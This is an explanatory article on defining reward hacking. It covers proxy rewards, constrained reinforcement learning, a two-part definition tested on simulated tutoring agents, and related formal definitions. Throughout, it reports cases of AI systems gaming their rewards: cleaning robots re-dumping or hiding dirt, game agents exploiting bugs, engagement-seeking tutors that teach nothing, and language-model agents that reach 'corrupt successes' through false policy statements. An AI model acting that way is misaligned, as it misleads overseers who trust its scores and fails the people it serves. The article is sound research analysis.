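# Reward hacking defined as high reward together with constraint violation

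## Rewards, constraints and the phrase "reward hacking"

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, acts in an environment that returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward next time. Researchers have used the phrase "reward hacking" since at least 2016, usually without a strict definition. In April 2026, Olukola and Rahimi proposed that an agent is reward hacking when it earns high reward and also violates safety constraints.

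### Policy, return and reward

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability for each available action in every state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, averaged over the different ways a run might go. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) write the return of a policy $\pi$ as $J(\pi)$. Like most researchers, they discount later rewards, multiplying a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number such as 0.95. At that rate, a reward at step 20 counts for about 36 percent as much as the same reward at step 0.

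Training pushes a policy only towards higher return, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the reward counts. The standard cautionary example is a cleaning machine. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Russell and Norvig warn that if you measure a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it removes, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again, for an eight-hour shift. By the time of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again had become a textbook case of reward hacking.

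Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt, a full sweep takes two hours, and the machine earns one point per gram collected. Without discounting, a policy that sweeps once and then stops has a return of 100. A policy that ejects all the dirt after each sweep and starts again fits four sweeps into the shift and has a return of 400. The reward gives no credit for a clean floor, so a competent learning algorithm will find the second policy.

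Points per gram are a proxy reward, the measurable reward on which designers train or score the agent. The true reward is a measure of what they want. A better candidate from the chapter gives the vacuum cleaner one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. The single sweep scores much higher on that measure because its floor stays clean for the last six hours of the shift, while the ejecting policy has a clean floor only for a moment at the end of each sweep.

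Russell and Norvig explained in 1995 why a designer might reward a cleaning agent for each gram of dirt it collects: weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. For many tasks the problem is worse, because nobody has the "true reward" in numerical form.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, measured both a proxy reward and the true reward in a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24, while the true reward counts the patches that reach the bin. Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The sensor's total alone could not distinguish them, since it averaged 24.0 for the policy that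 covers dirt and 23.9 for the one that carries dirt to the bin. The first policy delivered no patches, and the second delivered an average of 3.6 out of four.

### Constraints, budgets and feasible policies

A constraint is a limit on behaviour that designers state apart from the reward. The usual framework for it is the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, a second stream of numbers that counts violations, and a budget, the amount of cost that the constraint allows. There can be several constraints at once. The task is then to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost, on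 every constraint, stays within its budget. In the form that Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give for several constraints:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every constraint } i$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total cost on constraint $i$ (computed like the return, but with costs in place of rewards), and $d_i$ is the budget for that constraint.

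A policy is feasible if it keeps every constraint within its budget. The constrained optimum is the highest return that any feasible policy can reach. In the vacuum example, suppose each time the machine ejects its dirt onto the floor has a cost of 1, and the budget is zero. The ejecting policy has a cost of 3, so it is not feasible, and the constrained optimum is the 100 points of the single sweep. Any policy with a return above the constrained optimum has therefore broken at least one constraint.

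Designers could instead put the cost into the reward as a penalty, and this is a different thing. Take 50 points off for each ejection. The ejecting policy now earns 400 minus 150, which is 250, and still beats the honest sweep. A penalty sets a price, and a policy that gains enough can pay it. A constraint with a budget of zero has no price. (Many training algorithms do enforce constraints through penalties internally, but they adjust the penalty with the aim of bringing the cost within budget.)

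Because the definition limits expected cost, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the budget on some shifts. Suppose the vacuum's budget is raised from zero to 1, and a policy runs the full cycle, with its three ejections, on an average of one shift in three, and sweeps once and stops on the others. Its expected cost is exactly 1, so it is feasible, even though about a third of its shifts include the behavior the constraint is meant to limit. A budget of zero rules this out if costs are never negative, because even a rare violation then pushes the average above the limit. Anwar and colleagues call constraints with a budget of zero hard and those with a positive budget soft.

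A budget of zero does not always work, though. In their experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the costs. Its outputs never quite reached the end of their range, so every action had some cost. With a budget of exactly zero, no policy would have been feasible and no constrained optimum would have existed, so they used a very small budget instead.

Osei uses a cost to distinguish delivered dirt from dirt that is covered or still being carried, which the sensor cannot do. The cost is 1 for each patch the agent covers, plus 1 if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei proves that in this grid world the rise in the sensor's count always equals the number of patches delivered plus the total cost. The covering policy raises the count by 4 without delivering anything, so its cost is 4. The same equation gives the honest policy an average cost of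 about 0.3. The result is exact because Osei designed the world and could list every way of cheating in it, which is harder to do outside a toy environment. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to minimise travel time. A human driver will still obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by without anyone writing this down, but a reinforcement-learning agent has only the constraints that somebody wrote or that it learned from examples.

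### The phrase from 2016 to 2026

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "avoiding reward hacking" as one of five research problems. It describes the problem as a designer's objective having a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The running example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. The robot might disable its own vision, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. The paper also includes cases with no bad measurement in the ordinary sense, such as an agent that finds a bug in the code that computes its reward.

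The 2016 paper discusses constraints under a different problem, negative side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because the direct path is quicker. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have asked for the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The robot that breaks the vase has done its job but damaged something else on the way, whereas the robot that covers the mess has cheated on its job. Amodei and colleagues attributed both problems to a wrong objective but kept them separate. A definition of reward hacking that requires a broken constraint groups them together again.

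In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the title phrase for much the same thing. They defined it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome", and had by then collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues counted the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification. A simulated robot that exploits faulty physics in the simulator to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together is therefore also gaming its specification.

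Krakovna and colleagues place good and bad surprises on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. The flipped block is a success if the experiment is meant to test how well a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward, and a failure only if somebody wants stacked blocks. The same inventiveness also produced Move 37, the strange and pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

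Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, surveyed 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, most of them newly reported by the researchers involved. They use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably to mean an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and they divide the cases into two kinds. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, so the agent scores well without doing what the designers intended. In the second, the environment lacks constraints, and the agent exploits a gap the designers overlooked. Designers can address the first by changing what they reward, and the second by fixing bugs or stating limits they had left implicit.

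StarCraft II, a war game, provided one example of a flawed reward and one of a flawed environment. In the first, agents rewarded for damage learned to let enemy units regenerate their shields so that they could damage them again, the same trick as the vacuum cleaner's. In the second, agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought quite competently, and the rewards went up. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary rules. They add that if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving the area, the same behaviour would count as exploiting the reward.

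So the label depends on how the problem is fixed, and the same policy can carry either label. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the categories "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environmental limits together make up the task. This seems right, and it makes the categories more useful for deciding what to fix than for deciding whether anything needs fixing.

### Intent and measurement

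All of these descriptions depend on what the designers intended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations for language models, also defines reward hacking this way: a policy reward-hacks if it improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts "rather than improving the intended outcome". This definition explains well why reward hacking matters, but it is much less help to a researcher who has one trained policy and a record of its runs. The record contains rewards, and perhaps counts of particular events, but not the designers' intentions.

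Researchers can often recognize reward hacking without a definition by watching the policy at work. Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, on fire and going the wrong way, while scoring about 20 percent higher than human players. But observers can also miss reward hacking or mistake a legitimate strategy for an error. In one experiment, people judged video clips of a robot hand, and they rewarded it for hovering between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Go experts who saw AlphaGo's Move 37 suspected that the operator had made a mistake.

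The problem gets worse when researchers measure how often reward hacking occurs. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. These figures depend on what counts as an exploit, so the survey recommends that researchers state their rule along with their results. Two laboratories may not apply a rule such as "the designers would not have wanted this" in the same way.

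A usable test would have to use quantities that someone can compute for a given policy. Formal definitions such as the one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) replace intent with a true reward, which helps only where a true reward exists. The two-part definition replaces intent with stated constraints. In *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring systems, high return and constraint violation "must co-occur" for behavior to count as reward hacking. A researcher can calculate both from logged runs, provided someone wrote down the constraints first.

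## The two-part definition and the tutoring agents it was tested on

An intelligent tutoring system is software that decides what a student sees next, such as an explanation, a hint, an exercise or a word of encouragement. Designers can train one by reinforcement learning, but learning is hard to measure from one minute to the next, so they usually reward signs of engagement instead. The risk is a tutor that keeps students busy and teaches them nothing. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the two-part definition for this setting. Under their Definition 3.3, a policy $\pi$ exhibits reward hacking of degree $(\rho, v)$ if it meets both of these conditions:

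$$V^{\pi}(s_0) \ge \rho \, V^{*}(s_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert \mathbf{v}(\pi) \rVert_w > v$$

$V^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the policy's return from the starting state, and $V^{*}(s_0)$ is the best return. The policy's return counts as high if it is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the best return, so $\rho = 0.8$ requires at least 80 percent. The expression between double bars is the violation norm, a number from 0 to 1 that combines how often the policy breaks each of its constraints. The plain $v$ is the largest norm that still counts as satisfying the constraints. Olukola and Rahimi call a policy that earns high reward and satisfies all its constraints "effective, not hacking".

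The definition includes $\rho$ and $v$, so nobody can say whether a policy is reward hacking until someone has chosen values for both.

### Four constraints and one norm

In the test course, a simulated student learns 27 concepts of Python programming, from variables to inheritance. The system keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the student has mastered each one. Olukola and Rahimi set four constraints on the tutor:

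- Prerequisites: the tutor may teach a concept only if the student's mastery of everything it directly depends on is at least 0.5.
- Progress: over any ten interactions in a row, the student's mastery must rise by at least 0.0023 on average, counting the concepts that were open to the student but not yet mastered when the ten began.
- Cognitive demand: over any ten interactions, the average demand of the tutor's actions must be at least 0.4. Encouragement has a demand of 0, a simple explanation 0.2, a hint 0.3, a detailed explanation 0.4, an example or a knowledge check 0.5, an exercise 0.8 and a challenge 1.
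- Engagement tied to mastery: after a warm-up of ten interactions, the running total of engagement reward may not exceed 1.2 times the running total of mastery reward, once both are on a common scale.

The constraints catch different failures. For example, a tutor that sets hard exercises on concepts the student already knows keeps the demand high, but the student makes no progress.

The norm uses only the last three constraints. For each of them, Olukola and Rahimi compute a violation rate. For progress and demand, this is the fraction of ten-interaction windows in which the policy falls short, and for engagement it is the fraction of steps at which the running total is too high. With $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ as the rates for progress, demand and engagement, the norm is

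$$\lVert \mathbf{v}(\pi) \rVert_w = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(v_2^2 + v_3^2 + v_4^2\right)}$$

Every agent's rate of prerequisite violations is counted as zero. The constrained agent cannot violate prerequisites because the software removes forbidden concepts from its choices before it picks. The other agents had no such filter, but Olukola and Rahimi also set their rate to zero, reasoning that these agents by design do not target forbidden concepts.

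Squaring the rates gives extra weight to a constraint that a policy always breaks. A policy that breaks each of the three constraints in a third of its windows has a norm of 0.33. A policy that always breaks one and never the other two has the same average rate, but its norm is 0.58. However, the norm does not measure how badly a policy breaks a constraint. Ten interactions with an average demand of 0.39 count as one broken window, and so do ten words of encouragement in a row.

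The definition therefore has two layers of tolerance. Thresholds such as 0.4 and 0.0023 determine when a window violates a constraint, and $v$ limits how many such windows are allowed. With $v = 0$, a single violating window would exceed the limit.

### The four combinations

A policy's return can be high or low, and it can keep its constraints or break them, which gives four combinations.

| | Constraints kept (norm at most $v$) | Constraints broken (norm above $v$) |
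|---|---|---|
| High return (at least $\rho$ of the best) | Effective constrained behaviour | Reward hacking |
| Low return | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

Definition 3.3 covers only the top row. The names in the bottom row come from *ForesightSafety-VLA*, a robotics paper in which Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted test runs in almost the same way. They tested robot-control models on 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot cookware or a nearby fragile object, and recorded whether the robot finished the task and whether it crossed a hard safety limit in each run. The best of the four models with complete results finished safely in 42 percent of runs and unsafely in 6 percent. It failed safely in 37 percent and unsafely in 15 percent. The weakest model's figures, in the same order, were 20, 12, 31 and 37 percent.

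For both models, more than 70 percent of the runs with a violation were also failures. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), another test of robot-control models, likewise found that failed runs broke safety rules far more often than successful ones. So cases in the bottom right of the table are common, at least in robotics. For example, a robot that burns its gripper and drops the pot has broken a constraint without earning a high reward.

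Safe failure is also ambiguous, because a policy can keep its constraints by doing nothing. *MC-CPO*, the companion paper by Olukola and Rahimi, describes low-return policies as "collapsed or cautious", although a collapsed tutor is quite different from a cautious one. *SafeVLA-Bench* checks for inaction. In 70 of 81 pairings of a policy with a set of tasks, the robot touched something in every safe failure. In the other 11, at most 7.2 percent of safe failures involved no contact.

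In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call the top right of the table "corrupt success" when the agent is a language model. They tested three models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes the benchmark reported were corrupt, meaning they involved a violation such as a false statement about company policy or a breach of its rules. To count as clean, a success had to pass six checks, and GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged most of them. With fewer checks or a more lenient judge, fewer successes would have counted as corrupt.

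Both of these teams classify single runs, whereas Definition 3.3 classifies policies, using averages over many runs.

### A two-action example

*MC-CPO* includes about the smallest case in which the definition can distinguish hacking from other behavior. A tutor takes one action and the episode ends. If it chooses "hack", it receives an engagement reward of 1 and a constraint cost of 1. If it chooses "progress", it receives a reward of 0.6 and no constraint cost, and the student learns something.

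If a policy hacks with probability $p$, its return is $p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p$ and its expected cost is $p$. A policy that always hacks gets the best return, which is 1. There is only one constraint, so the violation norm can be $p$.

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $v = 0.1$, the return is high when $0.6 + 0.4p \ge 0.8$, which means $p$ is at least 0.5. A policy breaks the constraint when $p$ is above 0.1. It therefore meets both conditions, and is reward hacking, exactly when it hacks at least half the time.

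| $p$ | Return | Norm | Class at $\rho = 0.8$ | Class at $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Safe failure | Effective |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 | Safe failure | Effective |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.3 | Unsafe failure | Reward hacking |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

Two of the results at $\rho = 0.8$ look wrong. The policy with $p = 0.3$ takes the forbidden action in three episodes out of ten and earns more than any policy that never takes it, but it does not count as reward hacking because its return is too low. The policy with $p = 0$ earns the highest return possible without breaking the constraint, but it counts as a failure. Both results occur because $V^{*}$ is the highest return of any policy, including those that break the constraint, and a policy that never breaks it can reach only 60 percent of $V^{*}$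 here.

Lowering $\rho$ to 0.6 corrects both results, but it also stops the reward condition from excluding any policy. Every policy in this example earns at least 0.6, so at any $\rho$ of 0.6 or less, every policy has a high return. Reward hacking then means only breaking the constraint more than 10 percent of the time.

No intermediate value of $\rho$ avoids both problems. A policy that keeps the constraint has $p$ of at most 0.1 and earns at most 0.64. If $\rho$ is above 0.64, no policy can be effective, and if it is 0.64 or below, every policy that breaks the constraint also has a high return. This happens because more hacking always brings more reward here, which is the situation the definition is supposed to describe.

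### The four tutoring agents

The simulation in Olukola and Rahimi has more actions and more constraints, and nobody can work out its results on paper. Its struggling, average and advanced students start with mastery of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 and learn at different speeds. Each of four agents taught each kind of student in ten sessions of 150 interactions, for a total of 30 sessions per agent and 120 sessions, or 18,000 interactions, overall.

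At each step an agent chooses one of eight actions. One of them, encouragement, raises engagement by 0.8, more than any other action, but adds nothing to mastery. Olukola and Rahimi describe this as a worst case, because a real tutor's encouragement may keep a struggling student going.

The agents differ in what they are rewarded for:

- The engagement-only agent earns reward for engagement and nothing else.
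- The mastery-only agent earns reward for gains in mastery and nothing else.
- The multi-objective agent earns a weighted sum, with 30 percent of the weight on engagement, 50 percent on mastery and 20 percent on whether the action suited the student.
- The constrained agent earns the same weighted sum, but the software enforces the prerequisites and the demand constraint while it acts.

Olukola and Rahimi did not enforce the progress and engagement constraints on any agent, but checked them afterwards in the session logs. The relative return below is each agent's return divided by the highest return among the four agents.

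| Agent | Return | Relative return | Progress broken | Demand broken | Engagement tie broken | Violation norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-only | 148.84 | 1.000 | 53.8% | 70.8% | 67.7% | 0.645 |
| Multi-objective | 77.95 | 0.524 | 51.7% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 0.606 |
| Mastery-only | 47.52 | 0.319 | 25.0% | 39.1% | 32.9% | 0.328 |
| Constrained | 64.42 | 0.433 | 21.4% | 5.8% | 34.5% | 0.237 |

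About 69 percent of the engagement-only agent's actions were encouragement, hints or simple explanations, and only 1.3 percent were challenges. None of its struggling students mastered any concept, but neither did those taught by the other three agents, because 150 interactions is a short time to learn in.

The constrained agent has the lowest norm, mostly because the software enforced the demand constraint on it. On the two unenforced constraints, it did about as well as the mastery-only agent, slightly better on progress and slightly worse on engagement. A norm computed from those two alone would be 0.287 for the constrained agent and 0.292 for the mastery-only agent.

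The multi-objective agent chose encouragement in 32.6 percent of interactions, more often than the engagement-only agent (25.8 percent), even though half of its reward weight is on mastery. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement is a safe choice. It brings a guaranteed engagement gain of 0.8, which is worth 0.24 at a weight of 0.3, while the mastery gain from a real lesson is small and uncertain, especially early on or with a struggling student.

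The figure of 0.24 leaves out the scaling of the agents' rewards, and including it strengthens the case. The simulation multiplies engagement by 3 and mastery by 100, and a typical step adds about 0.01 to mastery. So encouragement earns the multi-objective agent $0.3 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, while a typical gain in mastery earns it $0.5 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. This comparison leaves out any engagement that a lesson also earns. Even with a 50 percent weight on mastery, teaching is not the more rewarding choice in every state.

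This explains why the multi-objective agent encouraged students so often, but not why it did so more than an agent rewarded only for engagement. Chance may partly explain the difference. The gap of 6.8 percentage points is about 306 of 4,500 interactions, or roughly two sessions. These agents also tend to get stuck on one action. When Olukola and Rahimi ran the constrained agent without its demand constraint, it repeated a single action for 85 to 93 percent of some sessions, and in one of them it chose encouragement 133 times out of 150. Three or four sessions like that could produce the gap. They tested the suitability of actions and the gains in mastery for significance, but not this difference.

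The safer conclusion is that the mastery term did not remove the incentive to encourage. Whether it made things worse is uncertain.

### Choosing the thresholds

Applying Definition 3.3 to the four agents requires choosing $\rho$ and $v$. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $v = 0.25$, the engagement-only and multi-objective agents are reward hacking, and the constrained agent is effective. The mastery-only agent is an unsafe failure because its relative return of 0.319 is below $\rho$ and its norm of 0.328 is above $v$. This fits Olukola and Rahimi's description of the constrained agent as the only one with both substantial reward and low violation.

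Small changes to either threshold give different results.

| Thresholds | Engagement-only | Multi-objective | Mastery-only | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0.4$, $v = 0.25$ | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Unsafe failure | Effective |
| $\rho = 0.3$, $v = 0.25$ | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Effective |
| $\rho = 0.5$, $v = 0.25$ | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Unsafe failure | Safe failure |
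| $\rho = 0.6$, $v = 0.25$ | Reward hacking | Unsafe failure | Unsafe failure | Safe failure |
| $\rho = 0.4$, $v = 0.20$ | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Unsafe failure | Reward hacking |
| $\rho = 0.4$, $v = 0.35$ | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Safe failure | Effective |

Only the engagement-only agent stays in one class throughout. Its relative return is 1 by construction, so it counts as high reward at any $\rho$, and it would stop being a reward hacker only if $v$ rose to 0.645. The constrained agent is effective only if $\rho$ is at most 0.433 and $v$ is at least 0.237, so it passes narrowly on both counts at $\rho = 0.4$ and $v = 0.25$. The mastery-only agent becomes a reward hacker once $\rho$ drops to 0.319, a doubtful label for a tutor that earns reward only when students learn. With the thresholds from the two-action example, 0.8 and 0.1, the engagement-only agent is the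 only reward hacker and the other three are unsafe failures.

Olukola and Rahimi do not fix either threshold. The closest they come is a dashed line at 0.25, labelled as a safety threshold for realistic deployment, but it applies to their severity score, which multiplies relative return by the norm, and not to $v$. They call the engagement-only agent a reward hacker because of its behaviour and scores, without working through Definition 3.3. A different benchmark, *Incident-Arena* (2026), sets numerical thresholds. AI agents carry out repairs, and a language model rates each run for suspicious behaviour from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt and 0.85 or more as an exploit, and the exploit is successful if the agent also receives the award. This is the same kind of two-part test, except that the award is all or nothing, so nobody has to decide how much reward is high.

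The results also depend on the thresholds inside the constraints. Olukola and Rahimi first set the progress threshold at 0.02, and every agent violated it in every window. A violation rate of 100 percent on one constraint puts the norm at 0.577 or more, so with $v = 0.25$ every agent would have counted as a violator and the constraint condition would not have distinguished between them. They then lowered the threshold to 0.0023 so that the mastery-only agent would pass about three quarters of the time. This makes the constraint useful for telling the agents apart, but the mastery-only agent's 25 percent violation rate is a result of the calibration and is little evidence of how well it teaches.

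The demand scale has a larger effect. Olukola and Rahimi took its values from three educational frameworks and say that the numbers only rank the actions, although the constraint averages these numbers. As a check, they rescored the same sessions with every demand value lowered by 20 percent, except those of encouragement and challenge. The constrained agent's violation rate for demand rose from 6 percent to 74.4 percent. If its other two rates are unchanged, its norm is about 0.49, and at $\rho = 0.4$ and $v = 0.25$ it changes from effective to reward hacking, although its actions are the same. The check shows that the agent's average demand, 0.433, was only just above the limit of 0.4. It does not show that the constraint fails, because an agent trained under the lower values might well have chosen harder actions.

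### Which reward the returns measure

The reward condition compares a policy's return with the best return, which only makes sense if both are in the same unit. The four agents had three different rewards between them. Olukola and Rahimi define the return in their results as "expected cumulative reward" but don't say whether they scored all four agents on one common reward or each on its own.

The returns in the table appear to be calculated from each agent's own reward. The mastery-only agent raised mastery by 0.014, 0.018 and 0.021 per concept for the three kinds of student, an average of about 0.0177. Multiplying this by 27 concepts and the reward scale of 100 gives 47.7. The table lists 47.52, and the difference is about what rounding would produce.

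If so, a relative return of 0.319 means that the mastery-only agent's mastery points came to 31.9 percent of the engagement-only agent's engagement points, which doesn't measure success at anything. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the designers had multiplied mastery by 200 instead of 100, the mastery-only agent could have taught in exactly the same way, but its return would have been 95.04 and its relative return 0.639. It would then count as reward hacking at $\rho = 0.4$ and $v = 0.25$.

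Scoring all four agents with a common reward could change which one ranks first. Suppose the multi-objective agent's 77.95 is its own weighted sum. Its students' gains in mastery contribute about 17 points and the term for suitable actions at most 15, so engagement must contribute the remaining 46 or so. Engagement has a weight of 0.3, so the agent must have earned at least 150 points of it before weighting, slightly more than the engagement-only agent's 148.84. Measured by engagement alone, the multi-objective agent would then have the highest return of the four and a relative return of 1 instead of 0.524. This estimate uses rounded averages, but it fits with that agent's greater use of encouragement.

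The choice of $V^{*}$ adds to the problem. Olukola and Rahimi use the highest return among the agents they tested, so every relative return depends on which agents are in the comparison. Without the engagement-only agent, the highest return would be 77.95, and the mastery-only agent's relative return would be 0.61. They acknowledge that the best return without constraints would be a more principled reference, and suggest approximating it by running the constrained agent with its constraints removed.

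They had in effect already done this, because the multi-objective agent has the same reward as the constrained agent but none of its constraints. The two agents' returns are therefore comparable whichever way the scoring worked. The constrained agent earned 64.42, which is 83 percent of the multi-objective agent's 77.95. If the multi-objective agent is the reference policy and $v = 0.25$, then even at a demanding $\rho = 0.8$, that agent is reward hacking and the constrained agent is effective.

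*MC-CPO* avoids the ambiguity by measuring every policy's return in engagement reward and comparing it with the return of an agent trained without constraints. A return is "high" if it is nearly as large as that agent's.

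## How the definition relates to Goodhart's law and to proxy-against-true-reward definitions

Olukola and Rahimi say they adapted their definition from one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and they name Goodhart's law as the idea behind it. In that 2022 paper, Skalse, Howe and colleagues compare a proxy reward with the true reward. Olukola and Rahimi replace the true reward with a list of constraints, so the same policy can count as reward hacking under one definition and as a success under the other.

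### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises one return and lowers the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room, while the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy return only by cleaning more rooms out of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least one point to its true return. Skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the true return never falls. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only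 the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers its true return from 2 to 1.

The pair is unhackable only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. For example, a robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, and does so on a random half of the days, both returns are 0.5, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

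Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial (every policy gets the same return) or the two are equivalent (they put all policies in the same order). This is because a policy's return is linear in its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward is therefore like a tilted plane over the space of visit counts. If two planes tilt in different directions, some small step goes up on one and down on the other, and a stochastic policy has room to take that step. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent hacking, because they have room for small steps too.

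Finite sets of policies are different because they leave gaps between policies. Skalse and colleagues originally stated in Theorem 2 that for any reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts, a second, non-trivial reward exists that forms an unhackable pair with the first without being equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any pair of non-trivial rewards is either equivalent or hackable.

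The correction concerns a degenerate case and doesn't change the broader conclusions, but the two-action tutoring example is an instance of that case. Its policies differ only in $p$, the probability of choosing "hack", so their visit counts lie on a line. Any non-trivial reward therefore rises or falls steadily with $p$, and any two such rewards change in either the same direction or opposite directions.

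Hackability is a property of two rewards in an environment, and it doesn't require any particular policy to have done anything wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it includes policies that an optimiser would hardly ever find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that a dishwashing reward would give no credit for doing so.

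### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition that excludes rewards nobody would choose as a proxy. For example, training an agent on the negative of the true reward would lower the true return, but it would be strange to call this reward hacking. They also wanted a threshold for the true return, because a policy with a mediocre true return has not necessarily hacked anything.

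They get both from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. It might be typical human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning. Their definition has two conditions:

- The proxy reward has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- A policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

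Laidlaw and colleagues test their definition in several environments, including a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is shorter total commuting time. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the autonomous cars were trained on speed alone, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left drivers stuck on the ramps.

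The table gives the median true return over five training runs in each environment. Returns for traffic and glucose are in thousands. The last column is for policies trained on the same proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
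| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five cases, training on the proxy alone made the true return worse than the reference policy's, and limited training on the same proxy made it better. The last column somewhat overstates how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose its kind and strength by looking at the true return, which designers usually cannot do.

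They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With $R$ as the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ as the proxy, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy, it is

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

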